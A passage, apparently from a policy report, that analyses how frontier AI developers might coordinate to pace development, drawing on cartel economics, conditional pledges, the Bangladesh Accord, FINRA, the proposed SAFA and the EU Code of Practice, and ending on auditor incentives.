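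d·(q − f)·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d + d·f)·(T − R)

With T = 10 and d = 0.8, a false alarm rate of 5% raises the required q from 0.5 to 0.65. False alarms make honesty less valuable because an honest developer may lose the agreement anyway. At a 5% rate, the agreement would last only twenty periods on average even if nobody cheated. Monitors could catch more cheaters by treating weak evidence as proof, but they would also accuse more innocent developers, so the agreement depends on how well they can tell the two apart.

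Economists have studied a similar problem among cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot observe one another's output and can infer cheating only from a fall in the market price. Because a drop in demand also lowers the price, the firms sometimes have to fight temporary price wars even when all of them have kept the agreement. An AI agreement could similarly respond to a suspected violation with a hearing and a limited suspension of everyone's obligations, though a milder response would deter less.

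The model also assumes that a cheater returns to the same position as everyone else when the agreement collapses. But a developer that had secretly trained a much better AI model might keep its lead. If this raised its payoff after the collapse from 1 to 3, the required q in the easiest case would triple, from 0.08 to 0.25. If it raised the payoff to 4 or more, the threat of collapse would not deter the developer at all, and the agreement would need to remove the advantage, such as by forbidding use of the AI model.

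Developers deter one another from cheating by threatening to race again, which would expose the public to the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. After a small violation, the honest developers might well prefer to forgive the cheater, and if everyone can foresee this, the threat is much less effective. A fine on the cheater alone avoids this problem, provided the cheater can't leave the agreement instead of paying.

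### Conditional commitments and minimum participation

These calculations concern developers that have already joined an agreement. Getting them to join is a separate problem, because the first to sign may be the only one. A conditional commitment, which binds a developer only if named others make or keep the same promise, reduces that risk. But if two developers each promise to slow down if the other does, both can keep their word by continuing at full speed. They still need a common starting date, and preferably an outsider to judge whether the condition is met.

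Treaties often protect parties from having to act alone by including a minimum-participation clause, under which nobody has any obligations until enough parties have joined. The economist Scott Barrett studied these clauses in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), a book on environmental treaties. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that slows down loses 3 but makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to every developer, including itself. A developer that slows down alone gets 1 − 3 = −2. If all five slow down, each gets 5 − 3 = 2.

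If the agreement takes effect only when all five developers have signed, each one signs, because it gets 2 by signing and nothing by refusing. If four signatures are enough, the four members get 4 − 3 = 1 each and the one that stays out gets 4, so every developer wants to be the outsider. A high threshold removes this temptation, but it also gives every developer a veto, including one that would rather have no agreement.

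The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett credited much of the treaty's success to the trade restrictions, because they made it costly to stay out once enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases also had a participation threshold, but countries met it without the United States, then the largest emitter. A threshold for AI would have to depend on the major developers joining, because signatures from five small companies would not reassure the leader much.

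Assurance contracts apply the same idea to private pledges. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, backers pay only if a project reaches its target, so nobody loses money on a project that too few others support. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if the target isn't reached. Even someone who expects the project to fail then gains by pledging.

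Under an assurance contract, developers could submit signed pledges to a neutral body that would reveal them only once enough had arrived. A company could then offer to slow down without first telling its investors and rivals that it was willing to. But this only solves the problem of getting developers to join. Once the contract takes effect, each developer has the same temptation to cheat as in the monitoring model.

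### Pledges by AI companies

Anthropic's original promise to pause training did not depend on what its rivals did. Its 2023 system of safety levels, in words quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

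Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix contains promises that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI has made conditional promises too. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), covers what it would do if a safer rival got ahead. Its *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers what it might do if a less careful rival got ahead.

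| Pledge | Condition | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its safety measures fall behind its models | Pauses training, whatever its rivals do |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
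| Anthropic, 2026 | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that it has contained the risk | Matches or exceeds their risk reduction, with a delay if necessary |
| OpenAI's charter | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to artificial general intelligence first | Stops competing with the project and starts assisting it |
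| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own requirements, after confirming the change in risk and announcing the adjustment |

Anthropic's policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic's promises to delay apply when it is clearly ahead or when every serious competitor is careful. They don't apply to a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic describes in its own argument about collective action. Amodei has written that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the race may usually be close.

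Anthropic promises to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, so it can carry on if it is unsure. It judges that evidence itself, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition holds. Independent auditors at every company could supply that information, so a conditional promise would be worth much more in a regime that gave them good access than it is today.

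Other parts of the policy make it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse. If it proceeds with a risky model largely because others would create similar risks anyway, it must publish its reasoning about competitors in a report that both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Its industry recommendations also include an incentive to join a common regime. They call for security against the strongest attackers outside a credible regime, but members need not treat one another as threats to their models.

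OpenAI's clause on rivals differs from the threat in the model, where the agreement collapses after one of its members cheats. Under the clause, a careless release by any frontier developer could lead OpenAI to relax its requirements, even if that developer had never promised anything. OpenAI said that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's and that any adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. But if several companies had such a clause, the least careful developer could still lower standards across the industry.

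Anthropic's change of policy also affected how far later promises could be trusted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make one if Anthropic couldn't. One can defend the change by arguing that the old promise would have handed the lead to less careful developers, but a company that drops a promise once it becomes hard to keep gives its rivals a reason to discount the next one. A promise that depended from the start on what competitors did might have damaged trust less, because everybody would have known when it lapsed.

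### From the employees' letter to a common limit

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The employees did not promise to slow down or ask their companies to do so immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Experts said the developers wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

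One signer, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it helped establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when people believe it, know that the others believe it, and know that the others know this. In an assurance game, common knowledge can be the only thing missing for cooperation, because each developer may privately favour restraint while wrongly assuming that its rivals don't.

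But the signatures are weaker evidence about companies than about their staff. A count reproduced by thezvi, using LinkedIn headcounts, found that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Many of the signers were senior, so these percentages probably understate their influence. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was missing. Its absence could matter more than the number of signatures if a promise takes effect only when every competitor is careful.

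State lawmakers went further than the employees. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to agree on a pacing framework immediately. Eight days later, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek wider agreement with authoritarian states.

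Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the first step. In the model, this raises q before anyone has agreed what would count as cheating. The order makes sense because a developer is more likely to promise restraint if it knows it will be able to check on its rivals. Amodei argued that companies should voluntarily set standards together while legislation was pending, and that embedded evaluators would make this work better (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that joint limits on the pace of development could break antitrust law.

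By late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers commit to common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models (*OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, The Straits Times). He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means a better model. He did not say what the initial limit should be or when it might take effect.

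A numerical limit leaves less room for argument about whether a developer has crossed it, but only if everyone measures the same thing. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought new capabilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. Other developers use different data, so their figures aren't comparable. A developer could also comply with the limit and still get ahead, because it can make a model more capable after initial training without changing the perplexity measured during that training. Pachocki recognised the difficulty and proposed combining perplexity with other measures.

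OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry, but the frontier developers had still not agreed on a pace. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get all of them to agree on one.

Anthropic slowed down on its own, to a degree. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and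 would make up for some of the lost time.

A delay is better evidence of a developer's intentions than a signature, because the developer has to give something up. It is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim that no developer can risk slowing down alone. Still, a company that wasn't ready to start training could describe an ordinary postponement as restraint, and outsiders would need to see its internal schedule to tell the difference. Six weeks is also short enough for a leading developer to risk without any promise from its rivals. Amodei argued for legislation in the same essay, and did not conclude that voluntary steps were enough.

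### The Bangladesh Accord of 2013

Competing clothing companies have bound themselves to much firmer terms. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which contained several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working for Western buyers had visited factories in the building but had not checked whether it was structurally sound. Brands compete on price and often share suppliers, so a brand that paid for repairs would also have been paying to make its rivals' clothes safer to produce.

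An earlier agreement had failed to overcome this problem. In 2012 PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed a fire-safety agreement with unions and labour groups that would take effect only when four companies had joined. Only the German retailer Tchibo joined it. This condition protected PVH from acting almost alone, but it didn't persuade enough other companies to join, so the agreement never took effect. The Rana Plaza disaster and the public anger that followed persuaded dozens of brands to sign a stronger version within weeks, and more than 200 eventually joined.

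The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a five-year, legally binding contract between clothing brands and trade unions. The two sides had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, which had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much clothing they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory at the same time. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence.

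Inspectors checked factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and the Accord published their reports with a plan for repairs. If a factory refused to make the repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. This joint threat was hard to ignore, even for a factory with so many customers that losing one brand would have meant little. The brands also promised to negotiate terms that let factories afford the repairs.

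The unions could enforce these promises against the brands. A dispute went first to the steering committee. Either party could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the company's home country could enforce the award. In 2016 two global union federations brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that they had not done enough to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it to pay for repairs. The brands' names stayed confidential, so the public knew that the unions could enforce the contract but not which brands they had brought cases against.

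By late 2014, inspectors had visited more than 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. Within the first five years, factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards identified. Many of the repairs were late, and the inspections had gaps. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed 13 people. The Accord had not been inspecting boilers, and added them to its inspections afterwards.

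Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies refused these terms, objecting to the legal liability, and founded a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which did not give unions an equal share of control. The Alliance also inspected factories, but companies that disliked the Accord's stronger contract could join it instead. Bangladeshi factory owners also resisted the Accord. Its inspectors could put them out of business, yet the owners had no seats on its committee. In 2020 a new national body with seats for owners, brands and unions took over the work.

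An AI agreement would be harder to make, mainly because the brands agreed to inspections of their suppliers, while AI developers would be opening their own laboratories. Competing brands could not use a report about a cracked column, so publication did the brands little harm beyond embarrassment. The brands also had less to gain from cheating. A brand that ignored a dangerous factory might save some money, but it would not gain a technical lead that its rivals could never close. There are far fewer frontier developers than clothing brands, which should make negotiation easier, but the agreement could fail if a single important developer refused to join.

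The unions' right to bring a case may be the most useful part to copy. Brands had little reason to take one another to arbitration, since each could expect the same treatment in return. The unions represented the people who could die in unsafe buildings. An agreement among AI developers alone would include nobody who represents the people at risk. It could give an auditor or a public body the right to bring a case, though developers would then be accepting much more risk than in any of their pledges so far.

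## Who writes the rules and who sits on the board

The unions could enforce the Bangladesh Accord because they had signed it alongside the brands, and they held as many seats as the brands on its committee. The people designing an AI regulator must also decide who gets power inside it: who founds it, who nominates its members, who can remove them, who votes on its standards and who can appeal its decisions.

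### Founders, nominators and the power to remove

The founders of a regulator usually write its constitution and choose its first board. If developers are the founders, they can start without waiting for a legislature and will probably cooperate with the regulator they have built. But the public already suspects rules that AI companies propose, and Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A developer left out of the founding group worries instead that the founders will write tests that suit the way they work. If a legislature can agree on a law, it can bind every developer, and it has a better claim to rule. Academics or charities could found a body with no stake in the industry, but no developer would have to give it access.

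Nominating board members raises similar problems. Developers know who understands the technology, but a sceptic would expect them to pass over anyone who had caused them trouble. If universities or consumer groups nominate the members, a developer may find a long-standing critic judging its models. Arbitration in the United States often deals with the same mistrust by using a strike list. A neutral administrator sends both sides a list of candidates, each side crosses out a few names, and the administrator appoints somebody from the rest. Each AI developer could likewise strike one name from a list drawn up by a neutral panel. The developer could keep out a person with a grudge, or a rival's former executive, but could not choose who judges its models. The method needs a long list, though, and there may be few qualified people without ties to a developer.

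The power to remove members may matter more than the power to nominate them. Members who can't be dismissed are free to decide against the company that nominated them, but even an impeccable member has to be careful if they could lose the job next month. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, illustrates the danger. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, appoints its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that had made it hard for the SEC to remove them. The SEC dismissed the board's chairman in 2021, a few months after a change of president, and in 2025, after another change, the next chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new head. Both departures may have been justified, but a developer would reasonably wonder whether an AI board whose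 members could be removed this way would keep the same rules after an election.

### Votes and appeals

People often demand that a board have an independent majority, but how much that achieves depends on the voting rule. Suppose a board has six independent members and five from developers.

| Rule for adopting a standard | If all five developers vote together | If all six independents vote together |
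|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (6 votes) | They need one independent to win | They win without any developer |
| Two-thirds (8 votes) | They can block anything, and need three independents to win | They can block anything, and need two developers to win |
| A majority of each group (4 independents and 3 developers) | They can block anything, but need four independents to win | They can block anything, but need three developers to win |

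Under a simple majority rule, the developers need to persuade only one independent member. A public that had been promised an independent board might not realise how close it is to industry control. The other two rules protect developers from standards that most of them think are unworkable, but also let them block standards that are merely expensive.

Developers won't always vote together. Under a simple majority, four of them and two independents could adopt a standard that hurts only the fifth. Under the two-thirds rule, the four would need four independents, which gives some protection to a developer the others vote against. When a standard burdens one company much more than the rest, a regulator could also ask its independent members to explain in writing why the standard is still necessary.

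Appeals reassure developers, but they can make a regulator more lenient. A company will appeal if its model is blocked, while the people a dangerous model might harm seldom have the right to appeal against its approval, or even know there is anything to appeal against. Officials who want to avoid being overruled therefore have a reason to approve models. As a partial remedy, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a supervisor with the power to halt AI development must record its decisions not to act, and that someone else must review them.

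Slow appeals are a further difficulty. If an appeal takes months and the halt stays in force, the developer loses its lead even if it wins, but if the halt lapses during the appeal, the public bears the risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggested a short emergency halt that only a separate independent body could extend, along with a right to a fast appeal. This would limit the damage from a mistaken halt, though the appeal panel would have to understand a new model within days.

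### How FINRA works

Recent American proposals often start from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body, usually funded by its members, that sets and enforces rules for them. Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the SEC has overseen financial markets partly through such bodies since 1934. Thomas wants Congress to create an AI equivalent.

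Every US brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees fund a $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as the SEC's. A firm that resigns to escape a rule must also leave the business. Competitors tolerate the rules because each knows that its rivals must follow them too.

The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors, called governors, to be independent of the industry. FINRA's by-laws have long reserved some of the other seats by firm size. Small and large firms elect three governors each, and mid-sized firms elect one. An AI body could reserve seats in the same way to reassure small developers, although it might have only one or two small members, while FINRA has thousands of firms to draw on.

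FINRA writes rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and customer protection, and the SEC supervises the process. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but for 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse them. Major changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects firms, and can fine them or bar them from the business. A firm or broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also remove a FINRA director who wilfully fails to enforce the rules.

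FINRA therefore combines industry money and expertise with oversight by the SEC, a public authority that can overrule it. Thomas reports that the SEC has compared this model with the alternatives and consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risks of capture and protectionism. The SEC has a stake in this conclusion, because it would need much more money and staff to do FINRA's work itself.

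The worst scandal in this system came before FINRA took its present form. Prices on the Nasdaq stock market then moved in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed in its duty to police the dealers, and then required a more diverse board, including seats reserved for the public.

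Christie and Schultz, two outsiders, discovered that pattern in trading data that anyone could buy. An AI regulator that was lenient with its members might escape notice for much longer, because outsiders have no comparable record of what happens inside a developer. The board's public members would therefore have to provide some of the scrutiny that trading data allowed outsiders to provide.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time and gradually pull the board away from public priorities. A professor with no industry ties might join an AI board and later accept a research grant from a developer. Requiring members to declare new interests every year would help, as would a waiting period before they could work for a developer.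 Critics also say that FINRA is too secretive and that it has a conflict of interest because it spends money from the fines it collects.

Thomas would give each AI developer a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by a new federal agency. He expects perhaps a dozen member developers. With 12 of them on the board, an independent majority would require at least 13 more directors, for a total of 25 or more. A board that large would probably leave the real decisions to committees, and Thomas would staff the committees that write audit rules partly with researchers on loan from developers. These researchers would know which tests are practical, but the public might see a balanced board and not notice that developers' own staff had helped write the rules.

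He also argues that large companies could not easily use an AI regulator to keep out challengers, because frontier models already cost billions and compliance would cost little by comparison. But even a rule that is cheap to follow can favour one developer over another, for instance by requiring a kind of safeguard that one has already built and the other would have to redesign its product to include.

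### Demis Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. Most of its board would be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt, but the rules would cover every frontier model sold in the United States, whatever its country of origin.

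Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust" (quoted in TechCentral), models would have to pass them before release in the US market. Hassabis wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

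The plan quickly won support from the heads of rival companies. Microsoft's Satya Nadella called it important, OpenAI's Sam Altman signalled support, and Elon Musk of xAI described it as a good starting point for discussions. A month earlier, the US government had put two of Anthropic's models under export controls, and the company had to disable them worldwide for two weeks, so developers had a strong reason to prefer published tests to a sudden order. It is less clear whether they would accept the body's decisions, because the plan did not specify how the body would settle disputes or who exactly would sit on its board.

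Amodei agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Under Hassabis's plan, by contrast, a developer that refused to submit a model during the voluntary phase would face no consequences. TechCentral quoted Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, as saying that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

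While participation is voluntary, the body needs developers to keep sending it models, so it has a reason to write tests that they find comfortable, and those tests may later become law. Hassabis's condition that the tests first prove effective offers some protection, but only if somebody outside the body and the companies judges whether they have. Making the tests compulsory from the start, however, would require developers to accept an untried procedure.

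The membership also fits developers' concerns better than the public's. Technical experts may know how to detect a model that helps with bioweapons, but they have no more right than anyone else to decide how much risk other people should bear. TechCentral pointed out that African governments would have no voice in a body that decided which models reached their markets. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that allied governments would hesitate to accept international standards from an American, industry-funded body, and that the public would not trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. But a board that took on these subjects as well would have less time for the dangers that only specialists can find.

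The Council on Foreign Relations recommended separating standard-writing from testing and funding the two differently. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay the people who define "safe" and "tested". Developers would help pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This looks practical, because writing standards should cost far less than running large tests. It would also answer part of the sceptic's complaint without asking taxpayers or charities to pay for all the computing. However, developers would still hold most of the expertise, so the people writing the standards would have to consult them constantly.

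### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House considered a plan based on FINRA, but a draft executive order stalled, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead without it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites people familiar with the matter who said the companies had been discussing one before Amodei's essay on pacing appeared on 12 September.

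Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies intended to set up SAFA without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. A working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but the report did not announce an appointment. Later reports, summarised in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), said that SAFA's standards would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. They did not say what SAFA could do to a developer that broke the rules.

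SAFA would thus be a private regulator like FINRA, but without a public agency like the SEC overseeing it. A firm that objects to a FINRA rule can ask the SEC to reject it, and a firm that suspects favouritism can take its case to the SEC and the courts. The SEC also decides how independent FINRA's board has to be. SAFA's founders could write these protections into its constitution, but they could presumably remove them unless an outsider had a veto. A developer that joined later would be relying on its three largest competitors not to do so.

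The effect on the public could be just as serious. Under FINRA's system, someone who distrusts brokers can at least hope that the SEC is watching them, but with SAFA, a sceptic would have to trust the founders' choice of directors. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel, so SAFA will probably face suspicion from a competitor as well as the public.

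SAFA's defenders could reply that its founders wanted federal oversight first and that a private body is better than an indefinite wait. Such a body could also gather the experience that a later law would need. The legislation Amodei outlined on 30 November would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. If SAFA's rules are likely to become the first draft of a statute, it matters even more who votes on them. A simple safeguard would be an expiry date, after which the founders would have to give up control or win approval again from a wider membership.

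The White House Accord leaves even more of the rule-writing to individual companies. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), which appears to discuss the Accord under another name, praised its flexibility but asked who would determine whether a company's internal controls were "robust". It also noted that smaller companies were not represented when the signatories agreed on rules that might eventually govern them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories had committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its own board meet by that date to review compliance. Such a committee can restrain its own company's executives, but rivals have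 no say in the standard and little reason to trust the committee's findings.

### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union gave developers no vote on the rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, but mostly in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes specific steps companies can take to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act applies to these companies whether or not they sign.

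The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI from September 2024. It appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, to chair four working groups. Nearly a thousand people signed up to take part, from AI developers, smaller companies, universities, civil society groups and organisations of copyright holders. They commented on three drafts, and the chairs decided what to change. The final version was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states then assessed whether it was adequate.

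The chairs could listen to everyone without needing majority support, so no bloc could veto the text. But their role made informal access to them very valuable. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers attended special workshops with the chairs, who had far less contact with other participants. Reporters Without Borders withdrew in March 2025 because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable news. Other critics objected when the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks developers had to assess to an optional list. The final version names four risks that every signer of its safety chapter must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It leaves developers more discretion over threats to fundamental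 rights.

Companies complained too. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that European rules might slow the development of AI. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including the developer Mistral, asked the EU to delay important parts of the Act for two years.

Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of balance, since companies and campaigners would each have reason to complain about almost any text in the hope of improving the next one. The signatures are more informative. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere all signed, so developers of very different sizes preferred the Code to the alternatives. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It might not have signed at all if the Code had not been divided into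 chapters.

The EU AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses must show it in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta could reject the Code, but it was still bound by the Act and could not stop its competitors from using the Code. The EU could therefore write rules that one major developer disliked. SAFA may not be able to do the same if it has to persuade each company to join.

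The public can easily see which companies signed the Code, but its effect on safety is much harder to judge. The Commission's power to enforce these parts of the Act began only in August 2026, so the AI Office depended on cooperation during the first year. Signers of the safety chapter send the Office their safety frameworks and reports on their riskiest models, but they have to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The public therefore cannot easily tell what signers did differently because of the Code. Comparing signers with Meta would not settle the question either, since a company that was already careful might have signed because the Code required it to change little.

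### A board with no seats for developers

Rosenbacke and colleagues would bar from the board any developer or investment fund that it judges. Their term sheet describes a board of five to seven members, including people from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI, as well as someone from a field with long experience of accountability, such as public health.

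Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one, which means four of the remaining six on a board of seven. Neither a developer nor a new president could dismiss a troublesome member, though colleagues could also protect a lazy one. Developers and large investors would pay into a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20%, so there would have to be at least five contributors. The same cap would prevent SAFA's three founders from funding it alone, so they would have to find other backers before they could start.

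The proposed body would have a much smaller job than SAFA or FINRA. It would read companies' public answers to questions such as who inside the company can stop a dangerous system, and judge whether each answer included a named person, a date, a number and a stopping procedure that someone had used or tested (or an admission that nobody had). It would not test models or certify their safety. The company would see the judgement before publication, and the body would print the company's reply unchanged. If no developer or fund had taken part after two years, the body would close.

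A developer would lose little by accepting such a board, because the board would not need to see its models or training methods. For the same reason, the public could not judge from the board's independence whether a particular model was safe. A body that tested models could copy the rules on removal and money, but it would need more technical members, and developers would have to trust people they had not chosen to protect their most valuable secrets. The term sheet also does not specify who would pick the first members, which a suspicious developer would ask about first. Three of its four authors disclosed that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

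### Union and public-interest seats inside companies

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, proposes putting outsiders on AI developers' boards. Her National AI Charter Act, released in October 2026 as a framework and not yet introduced as a bill, would require AI companies to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that each company's board would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Charter fees would fund a new federal authority to oversee compliance, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

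A director learns about a risky release while the company can still change it, but an outside regulator may not find out in time. Each outsider would sit on one company's board, so no developer would have to show its plans to a rival's representative. Competitors might therefore accept these directors more readily than a common board, provided every company had to have them. But three directors can be outvoted, and directors usually cannot publish what they learn, so the public would often see only that the company had gone ahead.

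Experience in Germany also gives reason for caution. Employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest German companies, although the chair, normally chosen by the shareholders' side, can break a tie. Volkswagen had such a board while it sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The seats gave workers influence over jobs and factories but did not bring the cheating to light. In 2014, road tests commissioned by American researchers showed emissions far above the legal limits, and regulators pressed the company until it admitted the deception. A union representative on an AI developer's board would face a similar conflict of interest if delaying a model threatened the jobs of the people who had elected her. The public-interest advocate would not have that conflict, but the framework would still have to specify who appoints her and whether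 the company could remove her.

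## Who chooses and pays the auditors

Board members will seldom test models themselves, so even a well-balanced board can make bad decisions if its auditors do poor inspections. In most industries, the company under inspection chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. AI developers often face even less outside checking. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that the organisations building the models also decide what counts as passing. Hiring an outside auditor improves on this only if the auditor can report bad news without losing business.

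Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and both expect the work to continue for five years. If the auditor fails an important model, the developer will hire somebody else, and the auditor loses $10 million. If the auditor passes the model despite serious doubts, it keeps the client unless somebody finds out. With a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million for honesty to be more profitable. A scrupulous auditor may be honest anyway, but it will tend to lose clients to less scrupulous ones.

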